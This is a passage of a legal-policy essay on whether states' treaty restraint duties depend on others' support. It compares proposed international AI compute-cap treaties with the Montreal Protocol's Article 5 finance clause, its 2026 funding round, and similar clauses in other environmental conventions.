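# Treaty duties that depend on the other side's performance, and whether AI restraint could be suspended when access promises are missed

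## What does it mean for one state's treaty duty to depend on another's performance?

Proposals for the international control of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat states unequally. A few leading powers, at present chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose systems, which researchers call frontier AI. Under some proposals, these powers would keep that capability under supervision, while other states would agree not to develop it and would later receive benefits such as computing time or access to finished models. If the benefits came late or not at all, whether the other states still had to refrain would depend on how the treaty links the two promises and, if it doesn't link them, on what general international law allows.

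States faced the same problem in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its Article 5 links developing countries' duties to finance and technology from richer countries. In such bargains, an *advantaged party* holds the money, technology or permitted capability and owes some of it to others. A *disadvantaged party* accepts limits and has a claim to support in return. A *restraint duty* is the disadvantaged party's promise to hold back, for instance by not using a chemical or not training an AI model above a set size. A *support duty* is the advantaged party's promise to deliver money, technology, access or a share of proceeds. A *conditionality clause* is treaty text that makes restraint depend on delivery, and a treaty can contain both duties without one.

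### Two AI proposals and what they owe to non-leading states

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It contains fifteen treaty articles with commentary and is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its main tool is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

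The draft's caps bind the United States and China too, but it still treats parties unequally. An Executive Council, which at first has only those two members, sets policy by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. The Council can also amend the treaty on its own, while other parties may only send it recommendations. Existing models stay in use, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train. States that have frontier models when the treaty takes effect therefore keep them, and other parties gain access only if the owner agrees.

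The draft mostly gives the other parties permission to buy hardware. Sales of AI chips carry a presumption of approval between parties and a presumption of denial to outsiders. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, needs the Council's consensus. The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. Scher and colleagues regard this access to hardware as a reason to join, and it is one for a state that would otherwise face an embargo. But a presumption of approval only removes an obstacle to sales, without obliging anyone to sell chips by any date or at any price.

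Elsewhere in the same work, they suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and their staged plan mentions pooled resources for countries that forgo their own programmes. The articles require neither. Six months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had listed benefit sharing among the mechanisms that might help rivals move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, but as an open research question, which the draft does not resolve.

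A party that thinks another has broken the agreement can complain. The accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, after which the complainant may take the matter to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI facilities. None of these measures loosens the limits on the state that complained. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself.

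A state can leave the agreement, but it must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one departure could set off a race. This is consistent with their view of the danger. If superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, a missed chip delivery does not justify letting training resume. But a disadvantaged party then has no lawful step between complaining and leaving, which requires it to give up its computing capacity.

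The second proposal fits the unequal pattern more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online July 2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose parties may not export nuclear material to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An International AI Agency would write safety standards and check compliance with them. Parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not passed this check. Belfield also proposes that a partnership of the United States, its allies and Western companies carry out frontier training, and thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China.

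The plan's conditionality clause protects the suppliers. The importing state must comply before it may buy chips. If it stops complying, sales stop, and if it returns to compliance, the suppliers can reconsider. Belfield notes that advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, so buyers have to keep coming back. A later phase of the plan could add chips that slow down or stop working without a regularly renewed certificate, which would give suppliers leverage over buyers even after a sale.

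The plan has no comparable provision for importing states. The agency's second task would be to promote "access and benefit-sharing", which might include skills training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. In his description of the agency and the chips agreement, Belfield sets no amount or deadline for that task and gives importing states no recourse if it goes undone. He concedes that critics may object to the plan, as they have to the NPT, for unfairly dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not.

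### Whether any such treaty exists

No treaty of this kind appears to exist as of December 2026. On 11 November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant published *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety negotiations has brought no progress") (2026). It reported that the AI100 project considers rules on AI risk possible only if the United States and China cooperate. A week later, Martin and Kelly (2026) were still arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development.

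The closest thing to a support promise is a political commitment. In February 2026, 88 states, including the United States and China, backed the Delhi Declaration, which came with a charter meant to help developing countries get chips at fair prices. TechRider.ro's *A fost semnat cel mai amplu acord privind inteligența artificială* (2026) reports that twelve states refused to sign until the text described its principles as voluntary and non-binding. A state that never receives fairly priced chips under the charter has therefore suffered no breach, and it gave up nothing in exchange.

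In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. The United States and China did not join the call. Instead, they set up their own dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. India did not sign the call either, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece that describes the existing international texts on AI as "vocabulary without obligation". The US president's science adviser had told the Security Council that the United States rejects centralised international control.

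Access can also end quickly under present arrangements. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Persuasion, reports that the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models from the American company Anthropic, and that Anthropic had to disable both. Foreign users had no treaty to invoke, but under a treaty with a support duty, the same order could have put the United States in breach.

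### An invented treaty

No real AI treaty contains both duties in full, so the test case here is an invented treaty whose terms no government has proposed. Under it, two leading powers owe 40 excluded states 100 million accelerator-hours of computing a year. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The two powers also owe those states access to each new model within 180 days of its commercial release. The excluded states must not train any model using more than 10^25 operations.

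About 11,400 chips running nonstop would supply a hundred million hours a year. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that many chips would cost roughly $360 million, not counting buildings and electricity. An equal split would give each excluded state 2.5 million hours a year. Scher and colleagues also estimate that 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic rate need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, one training run at the cap of 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, slightly more than a state's yearly share. The cap is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and half of what Belfield estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

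Suppose that in the third year the leading powers deliver 60 million hours instead of 100 million and open their newest model to the excluded states on day 300.

### What a missed promise can do to a restraint duty

The shortfall might mean that the cap never started to apply. For that, the treaty would have to make the duty begin only on delivery, for example by binding an excluded state to the cap only from the day it receives its first full yearly share. Until then, the state may train at any scale without breaching the cap. This condition protects excluded states if the leading powers never deliver anything. It doesn't help a state that receives its full share in the first year but not in the third, because the duty has already begun.

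With an excuse, by contrast, the duty still applies and the state violates it, but the other parties cannot hold that lapse against it. Excuses suit duties that cost money to perform. Suppose the treaty also required each excluded state to audit its data centres with equipment from the leading powers, and the equipment never came. It would be natural to excuse a missed audit in the third year, but the fourth year's audit would still be due.

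This reasoning applies poorly to the cap itself. A country may be unable to replace the chemicals in its refrigerators without finance, but it needs no outside help to refrain from training a large model. If support for AI restraint fails to arrive, the country can usually still hold back, though it goes unrewarded. An excluded state would therefore have to rely more on the argument that it held back in exchange for something it did not get than on its own lack of means.

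*Suspension* stops a duty temporarily. The state remains a party to the treaty, and the duty resumes when the cause ends. If the treaty allowed suspension, an excluded state could lawfully begin a run above 10^25 operations once someone with the authority to decide found that the leading powers had failed to deliver. It would have to stop such runs again when the missing 40 million hours arrived. In the meantime, it could still claim those hours, and its other duties, such as admitting inspectors, would continue unless the suspension clause covered them too.

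*Release* permanently ends the duty for that party. Even if the leading powers later delivered all 40 million hours with interest, the released state would still be free to train unless it agreed to a new limit. Release is a more severe threat than suspension, but also a clumsier one, because it removes the leading powers' reason to deliver what they owe, whereas under suspension they can restore the cap by delivering the overdue hours.

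All four effects differ from *withdrawal*, in which a state leaves the treaty altogether. Withdrawal clauses commonly require notice and sometimes a statement of reasons, but not proof that another party breached the treaty. A withdrawing state also gives up its future rights along with its duties. In the invented treaty, it would lose its claim to next year's computing time and to access to later models, whereas a state that only suspends its cap keeps both. Withdrawal is therefore a poor remedy for a government that wants these benefits more than it wants to train large models.

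### Duties exchanged in pairs and duties that run to everyone

Even clear wording on suspension does not settle who is harmed when a state uses it. Some treaty duties are exchanged like goods for payment. Two states may grant landing rights to each other's airlines, and if one closes its airports to the other's planes, the other can do the same. The suspension then affects the party that broke the bargain. This is also true when thirty states sign one air-services treaty, provided that the rights run between pairs of states and a party can withhold them from one partner while honouring them toward the rest.

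Other duties are owed to all the parties at once. A state that has agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere cannot resume testing against one treaty partner alone, because fallout drifts over the others too. If a single rich member had promised that state aid and never delivered it, a test would harm many countries that had kept their word. The law of breach gives states some room to answer non-performance with non-performance, but it is harder to apply in such a case. Arms control adds a complication, since each party holds back largely because the others do. A serious violation by one can weaken every other party's reason for restraint, even though no two of them exchanged anything directly.

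The invented treaty mixes the two structures. Computing time is divisible, so the leading powers can deliver it to 38 states and give two less than they were promised, and it is easy to tell which states have a grievance. The 10^25 cap is harder to divide. If large models are dangerous, which is the treaty's premise, a run by one excluded state endangers the 39 others as much as the two powers that failed to deliver. Drafters could reduce the problem by making something that mainly benefits the leading powers conditional instead, such as a fee or a right to inspection data. Excluded states could then respond while keeping to the cap, though losing these benefits may matter too little to the leading powers to make them deliver.

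## How does the Montreal Protocol tie developing countries' duties to finance, and has the tie been used?

The Montreal Protocol has been in force since January 1989. Each party must limit its production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were among the first chemicals it covered. Many manufacturers replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and the parties later agreed to phase those out as well. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty has 198 parties, and 173 of them had ratified the Kigali Amendment by July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the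 Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

The original 1987 text gave developing countries a grace period. The parties added the link to finance three years later in London, when they set up the Multilateral Fund and rewrote Article 5.

### Article 5, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 5*, in the current text published by the Ozone Secretariat (the treaty's administrative office), lets a qualifying developing country comply with the early controls ten years late "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". A country qualifies, and is known as an Article 5 party, if its annual use of the first chemicals on the treaty's list was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined or at some point before 1999. It must stay under the same limit during the delay. A country of 50 million people could therefore use up to 15,000 tonnes a year, after weighting each chemical by the damage it does.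 Neither the delay nor its length depends on how much money is in the Fund.

Under paragraph 5, the treaty's conditionality clause, both developing the capacity of Article 5 parties to meet their obligations and their actual implementation of the controls "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" under Article 10 and the transfer of technology under Article 10A. The parties have kept extending the clause along with the controls. In 1990 it applied only to CFCs, halons (used in fire extinguishers) and two solvents. The current version also covers HFCs and the other chemicals added since.

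Paragraph 6 sets out a procedure for applying that general statement. An Article 5 party may notify the Secretariat in writing, at any time, that it cannot carry out some or all of the controls. It must claim to have taken "all practicable steps" and that the cause is inadequate performance of Articles 10 and 10A. The first claim would be hard to support if the government had never set up import licences, which cost little, and the second if consumption had risen because of smuggling. The Secretariat must immediately send a copy of the notice to all parties. They consider it at their next meeting, where they must give "due recognition" to paragraph 5 and "decide upon appropriate action".

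Under paragraph 7, nobody may invoke the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the party that gave notice until the parties meet, and the meeting can extend this protection. The parties next meet in Nairobi from 25 to 29 October 2027, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). A notice given in January 2027 would therefore protect the party for about nine months, unless the parties held an extraordinary meeting sooner.

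Paragraph 8 required the parties to review the situation of developing countries by 1995, including whether money and technology were reaching them, and to revise the timetable if necessary. Under paragraph 8 bis, which was added later to record the outcome, developing countries covered by Article 5 kept a ten-year delay on the timetable agreed in London, although richer countries had accepted a faster one at Copenhagen in 1992. Rwanda, for example, phased out CFCs in 2010. The review affected how quickly developing countries had to act but left the duty to phase out in place.

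Under paragraph 9, the parties decide on a notice using the rule in Article 10. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. About 50 parties fall outside Article 5, so some 25 of them could block a decision that every other party supported. Article 5 parties can also block a decision that the donors favour.

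### What the donors owe

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* obliges the parties to maintain a financial mechanism that "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties, so that they can comply. An incremental cost is what a country or company spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace a production line anyway, and a new line would cost $1.2 million with the old chemical or $2 million with a substitute. The incremental cost is $800,000. The Multilateral Fund may pay it as a grant or on concessional terms, and the money must be additional to other aid.

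The promise covers only "agreed" costs. The parties decide which categories of cost count and set the Fund's overall policies, while an Executive Committee develops the detailed rules and oversees spending. The committee consists of seven Article 5 parties and seven others, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). If it rejects a cost, that cost is not agreed, and the rejection doesn't by itself breach Article 10. A developing country could therefore face a bill it cannot pay even though every donor has met its obligations. It could still argue under paragraph 6 of Article 5 that the parties have not implemented Article 10 adequately, but it would have to persuade many of the same governments that rejected the cost.

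Whether a donor is legally bound to pay is less clear. Under Article 10, the parties outside Article 5 "shall" finance the Fund, in proportions based on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. The parties decide the size of each three-year budget and each contributor's percentage. This looks like a duty to contribute something and, after a budget decision, a particular share, but the treaty fixes no sum in advance. A donor could therefore argue successfully for a small budget without breaking any rule, but it would struggle to defend paying nothing under Article 10 after joining in a budget decision.

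According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the European Union in July 2026 cited Article 10 as encouraging parties outside Article 5 to contribute. The article's wording for those parties is firmer. It encourages only contributions from "other Parties", meaning developing countries.

Article 10 sets no penalty for late payment, such as interest or the loss of a vote. How the parties handle arrears in a separate, much smaller fund, which pays for the Secretariat, gives some idea of how they treat late payers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that in 2025 they urged debtors to pay promptly and in full, and asked the head of the Secretariat to open discussions with any party two or more years behind. In forecasting that fund's cash, the Secretariat assumed that only 70 to 80 per cent of contributions would arrive. For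 the Multilateral Fund itself, the parties let contributors pay in their own currencies at a fixed exchange rate, partly to encourage payment on time.

The support duty also covers technology. Article 10A requires each party to take every practicable step to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reach Article 5 parties quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". It sets no deadline, price or list of technologies. Private companies often own the patents and know-how, but the treaty binds governments, so a donor could say that it had encouraged its companies to license a process and they had declined. An Article 5 party could more easily prove that the Fund was short of money than that a transfer had been unfair.

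### What a notice changes

A party that gives notice is still bound by its consumption limit. If it exceeds that limit in the months after its notice, the other parties must wait before they can invoke the non-compliance procedure. Notice does not suspend the duty, because nothing in Article 5 stops the duty from applying. It is closest to a provisional excuse, which the meeting may confirm or refuse.

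The treaty leaves "appropriate action" undefined. The meeting could find more money, allow more time or extend the protection. It could also conclude that the party had not taken all practicable steps, and do nothing. It need not decide whether the donors failed. For example, it could give a country two more years and attribute the delay to local circumstances. That would spare the donors a formal finding of failure but leave the country with no ruling to rely on next time.

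The voting rule makes an outcome generous to developing countries difficult without the donors' consent. In practice the parties have been more cautious than the rule requires, and have sought consensus instead of voting. In July 2026, when two countries were competing for one committee seat, the treaty's Executive Secretary warned that a vote would be the first time in 40 years that the parties had failed to find consensus, according to a draft meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat. The parties settled the matter without a vote. If they handled a notice under paragraph 6 the same way, a single determined donor or developing country could hold up the decision.

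A government in difficulty has another route. Under paragraph 4 of the non-compliance procedure, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), any party that cannot comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts" may report itself and explain why. The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which looks for the causes and exchanges information with the Fund's Executive Committee. Its recommendations to the full meeting may include help. A party that takes this route doesn't have to accuse the donors of anything, but it loses the protection of paragraph 7, which would have shielded it from this procedure. Self-reporting may well be the better choice for a government that wants a new timetable and some technical help, and that will need the donors' goodwill in the next funding round.

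Under the same procedure, any party may submit concerns about how another party is carrying out its obligations. The text does not exempt obligations under Article 10, so an Article 5 party could report a donor that had not paid its share. The donor would have three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances required it. The Article 5 party would still have to meet its own limits while the committee considered the complaint.

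### Two readings of "depend"

Lawyers could read paragraph 5 in two ways. It could be a legal condition, so that a restraint duty does not bind if the matching finance or technology does not arrive. Or it could be a factual statement that poor countries will not manage the phase-out without help.

The two readings of paragraph 5 give different answers if, for example, an Article 5 party still imports HCFCs in 2031 because the Fund never paid to convert its air-conditioner factories. If the paragraph is a condition, the country has broken no rule and can say so whenever someone complains. If it is a statement of fact, the country is in breach and needs to give notice or report itself, then hope for a sympathetic decision.

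Some features of the text favour the first reading. The sentence is in an operative article, when the drafters could have put it in the preamble with the treaty's other general observations. It refers to implementing the controls as well as to the capacity to implement them. Paragraph 6 also requires the meeting to take account of it, which would be odd if the sentence had no legal weight.

The second reading is better supported. Paragraph 5 refers to "the obligations" of Article 5 parties as already existing, and predicts what carrying them out will require. When the drafters wanted to relax a duty, they did so explicitly, as in paragraph 1, where a party "shall" be "entitled to delay" its compliance. Paragraphs 6 and 7 are the hardest to reconcile with the first reading. If the duty lapsed whenever support fell short, a country would still be in compliance, so it would not need to notify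 anyone, show that it had tried everything practicable, or be protected from a non-compliance procedure.

A reading between these two fits the whole article best. Paragraph 6 gives legal consequences to the fact stated in paragraph 5 by requiring the meeting to weigh it. A developing country therefore has a right to a hearing at which inadequate finance counts in its favour, but it may not decide for itself that its duty has ended.

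This wording would help excluded states very little if it were copied into an AI treaty. A state can give notice under paragraph 6 only if it is "unable" to comply, and no state needs outside help to refrain from training large models.

### The bargain in London

The clause arose from a dispute over who should pay. China and India had stayed outside the 1987 treaty. Their use of CFCs was low for their size, but they expected it to rise quickly as more households bought refrigerators. Without them, the phase-out in other countries would have achieved much less. Both governments argued that the industrial countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to end it. China wanted a dedicated international fund. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, pressed equally hard on technology, because Indian companies did not want to depend on a few Western chemical firms for the substitutes.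 The United States resisted a new fund until shortly before the meeting.

The parties agreed on $160 million for the Fund's first three years, with up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China became a party to the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

In addition to the Fund and the clause, developing countries gained more say over the controls through the London Amendment, contained in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). Until then, a vote to tighten the controls needed the support of parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the heaviest users. The amendment instead required separate majorities among Article 5 parties and the rest, so developing countries could now stop the others from imposing a faster timetable on them.

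The donors protected themselves as well. A new passage in the preamble acknowledged that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable", in effect an assurance that the bill would be limited. Article 10 ends by stating that the mechanism does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems, which governments expecting much larger demands over climate change had good reason to want. A notice under Article 5 goes to a meeting where decisions also require a majority of the donors, so no developing country could use the clause to penalise them without considerable donor support.

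China and India accepted terms that gave them a fund, a share of control over it, and a formal hearing if the money proved inadequate, but not a right to stop performing their duties.

### The record of use

No notice under paragraph 6 has become a well-known precedent, but a party may still have given one. The Secretariat's files would settle the question, because the Secretariat must send every notice to all the parties. If there were no notices, developing countries may have received enough support to comply, or they may have preferred to report themselves and negotiate. They may also have used the clause mainly as an argument in funding talks, where it can have an effect even if no one invokes it.

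The parties have suspended treaty rights, but the state that lost them was a developing country. In November 2025 they suspended the rights and privileges of North Korea, an Article 5 party, relating to trade in HCFCs with other parties, so the Protocol now permits no such trade. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes this as the first measure of its kind. Under the non-compliance procedure, the meeting can "call for steps" to bring about full compliance, and the parties' list of possible responses runs from assistance through cautions to suspending specific rights.

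North Korea's situation also shows that paragraph 6 of Article 5 does not address cases where donors are willing to pay but another rule of international law prevents delivery. United Nations sanctions bar the country from importing most machinery. If those sanctions kept out equipment that the Fund would otherwise have supplied, North Korea could have argued that it lacked the means to comply. But a Security Council decision would have caused the shortfall, and it is doubtful whether that counts as "inadequate implementation" of the finance and technology articles.

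### The funding round of November 2026

The Fund's latest budget is a practical test of the conditionality clause. The parties met in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets, according to a summary the Ozone Secretariat published on 11 November.

The treaty's expert body on costs, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, had estimated much larger needs. Its first figure, in May, was $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. Most of that was for HFCs, with a further $451 million to $573 million for HCFCs and $129 million for national ozone offices and routine activities. By November the panel had lowered the range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as The New Times of Rwanda reported in an article carried on allAfrica. (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces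 $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) credits the same range to a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, but it follows closely from the panel's first estimate.)

The package covers 57 per cent of the low estimate and 41 per cent of the high one. The new money alone covers between 21 and 29 per cent. The total is 28 per cent below the record $965 million for 2024–2026. That record was close to the panel's estimate for the period, which was about $1 billion according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

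The donors replied that the Fund had not spent what it already had. At the working-group meeting in July, Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded the needs of Article 5 parties, and New Zealand complained that overestimates produced large rollovers. The United States had made a similar case when the parties set the terms for the cost study. According to the campaign group EIA, it said repeatedly that the last budget had been too high and that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The $335 million carried forward is about a third of the total 2024–2026 package, which gives the complaint some support.

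Unspent money can have two explanations, though. Countries may have needed less than the panel thought, in which case donors can fairly count the surplus toward the next three years. Or projects may have moved slowly. A country needs an approved national plan before it can receive most of its HFC money, and by October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). If slow approvals explain the surplus, the money is still needed for the delayed work and can't be used for anything else. The totals alone do not show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

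Donors also objected to how the panel had calculated its estimate. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to start from countries' actual consumption, but the panel had started from their baselines, as its instructions required. For HFCs, the baseline of most Article 5 parties is their average consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, which can be well above what a country actually uses. A hypothetical country that used 2,000 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 1,000 would have an HFC baseline of 2,650 units. From 2029 it would have to stay at or below 2,385 units, which is 10 per cent less than its baseline. If it still consumed 2,000, it would already comply and need no money for this first cut, but a calculation from the baseline would include the cost of removing 265 units.

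That objection has merit, but it assumes that consumption stays flat, and demand for cooling in developing countries is growing quickly. The panel raised its estimate by assuming that all 19 Article 5 parties still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, which it admitted was optimistic. It lowered the estimate by leaving out digital tools and the recovery and safe disposal of used refrigerants, although Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted costs of this kind included. Cuba added that small countries bear fixed costs out of proportion to the quantities they use. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon asked the parties to match the Fund's budget to the needs the panel had identified. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency recommended a budget comparable to the last one, well below the bottom of the panel's range.

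The Secretariat described the package in its summary as ensuring "continued and adequate support", but according to EcoPortal, many delegates felt that it did not reflect the real and growing needs of the next three years. Both views are weak evidence of whether the sum is enough. The Secretariat serves all the parties and had just helped to organise the compromise, while governments that hope for more money would be likely to complain about most figures.

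Before the deal, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, came close to the language of Article 5 when she asked the meeting for an ambitious budget. "We start with resources, because everything else depends on them," she said, according to The New Times. The newspaper does not report that she cited paragraph 5 or suggested that Rwanda's obligations would lapse without the money, and EcoPortal does not report such a claim from the dissatisfied delegates. Both are short press reports of a meeting that lasted nearly a week, so another delegation may have raised the point.

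A legal claim would in any case have been premature, because paragraph 6 covers a country's inability to comply, and the Secretariat's October briefing found that almost all parties had met their first HFC targets. The harder deadlines come later. Most Article 5 parties face their first HFC cut in 2029, and Article 5 parties must end HCFC production and consumption by 1 January 2030, apart from a small allowance, mainly for servicing existing equipment. If the donors have underestimated the need, the first countries to miss a target will be able to cite in a notice the documented gap between the experts' estimate and the funding.

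Developing countries (the Article 5 parties) will also have to explain why they agreed to the $695 million budget. The donors will say that a sum everyone agreed to cannot amount to inadequate implementation of Article 10. A developing country could reasonably answer that it accepted the best offer available, and that agreeing to a budget is different from agreeing that it is sufficient. But the meeting cannot act on that answer without the support of a majority of the donors.

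### Why the treaty worked, and how much the clause had to do with it

The Secretariat reports that the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Advocates of conditionality clauses can cite the Protocol as a treaty that had one and succeeded, but at least three other things operating alongside the clause could explain the result.

One explanation is that affordable substitutes became available. Chemical companies developed replacements for most uses of CFCs, and some users saved money by switching, such as electronics manufacturers that found cheaper ways to clean circuit boards. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, so they could wait while companies in richer markets paid for the early mistakes. If compliance was cheap by the time it was due, developing countries had little reason to invoke the clause.

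Trade limits may have mattered more than finance for membership. Under the London Amendment, each party had to ban imports of the first controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A small country that made no CFCs had a strong reason to join, because it would have lost its legal supply by staying out but could keep buying for years as an Article 5 party. This reason was probably weaker for China and India, which had chemical industries and large home markets. Both joined after the Fund existed, which suggests the money influenced them, although they faced the trade limits at the same time.

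The Fund is the third candidate, and the most plausible explanation for how poorer countries complied once they had joined. It has paid to convert factories and train people who repair cooling equipment. In Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10*, Durwood Zaelke, who heads an institute that campaigns for fast cuts in greenhouse gases, credits the Fund, longer timetables for developing countries, and binding schedules that gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. His account is sensible, but he has long promoted this treaty and doesn't compare it with a case where one of these elements was missing.

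Such a comparison is difficult because nearly every developing country received the delay, the trade incentive and the money together. Even without paragraph 5, the Fund would have helped countries comply, since a factory manager needs the grant, not the legal link. The clause may have helped persuade large developing countries to sign, and may have strengthened their bargaining position each time the parties negotiated a budget. It is much less certain whether the clause can protect a country that has run out of money and missed its target. The 2029 and 2030 deadlines may be the first serious test of this in some time.

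## Which other treaties make duties depend on support, and how binding is the link?

In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's parties tied developing countries' phase-outs to finance. Negotiators put similar clauses into the UN conventions on climate change and biodiversity in 1992, and into the Stockholm Convention in 2001. The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. None of the three conventions copied the notice-and-hearing procedure that goes with the Montreal clause. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, contains much more procedure than these conventions do.

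### Three environmental clauses

Under Article 4(7) of the climate convention, the extent to which developing countries "will effectively implement their commitments" depends on how well developed countries meet theirs on finance and technology. The article adds that economic development and ending poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". Article 20(4) of the Convention on Biological Diversity is almost identical. Article 13(4) of the Stockholm Convention also makes implementation depend on technical assistance, and it requires the need to protect health and the environment to be considered alongside the priority of development.

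Poor performance by developed countries triggers all three clauses, but the clauses don't specify how much money is enough, over what period, or which country must have failed to pay. The matching duties to provide support are collective. The climate convention, for example, obliges a group of richer countries to provide new and additional money for agreed costs, but it doesn't set a share for each country. So even if a developing country showed that the total was too small, every donor could still say its own contribution had been fair.

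The clauses also name no body to judge compliance. The climate convention required its parties to consider a consultative process for questions about implementation, but they never set one up. The biodiversity convention has no compliance committee of its own. The Stockholm parties argued for almost two decades before agreeing on compliance procedures in May 2023, so a developing country can now at least cite Article 13(4) to a body that reviews compliance.

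How much a clause matters also depends on the duties it covers. The climate convention mainly asks developing countries to report their emissions and run national programmes, and many biodiversity duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". The Stockholm Convention does require restraint, since its parties must stop making and using listed chemicals unless an exemption applies. A country might still run old transformers filled with PCBs because no donor paid for replacements, even though the convention aimed to remove these industrial oils from equipment by 2025. The country could cite Article 13(4) to explain the delay, but the article gives it no extra time and no protection from a complaint.

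The recorded uses of these clauses are political. In 2001 the parties to the climate convention adopted a framework for building capacity in developing countries. Their decision, reproduced by the London research institute IIED, cites Article 4.7 among the provisions that guided them. The clause supported a request for help but did not relieve any party of a duty. Developing countries have cited the clauses in the biodiversity and Stockholm conventions in much the same way, in talks about money. No party is known to have won a ruling that any of the three clauses suspended its obligations.

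### Legal condition or political expectation

The argument that these clauses are legal conditions rests on the bargain behind them. A note from about January 1992 by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, now AALCO, records the negotiating guidelines for the climate convention, which had one working group draft both the limits on emissions and the finance that would let developing countries cover their extra costs. Developing countries could therefore argue that they had accepted the duties and the money as a single package. They could add that interpreters normally assume every treaty provision has some effect, and that a clause would have none if it only predicted that poorer countries would do less without aid. On this view, a country that receives half of the agreed support owes correspondingly less.

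The wording counts against them, though. Like the Montreal clause, these clauses treat the duties as already existing. They use "will", while the articles that oblige developed countries to pay use "shall". They also give no formula for turning a shortfall in money into a reduction in duties, so each country would have to work out its own. The most damaging point is that the climate and biodiversity negotiators had Montreal's procedure as a recent model but adopted only the general statement.

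The middle reading that fits the Montreal clause is more persuasive here too. ICLRC's *States' Obligations in Relation to NDCs* (2026), a Russian research centre's study of national climate pledges, distinguishes provisions of the Paris Agreement that create obligations from those that record shared expectations. It notes that the latter can still help to interpret the agreement and assess how well states carry it out. If Article 4(7) works this way, a body reviewing a developing country's record should take missing finance into account, but the country's duty continues.

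### How the WTO's Category C works

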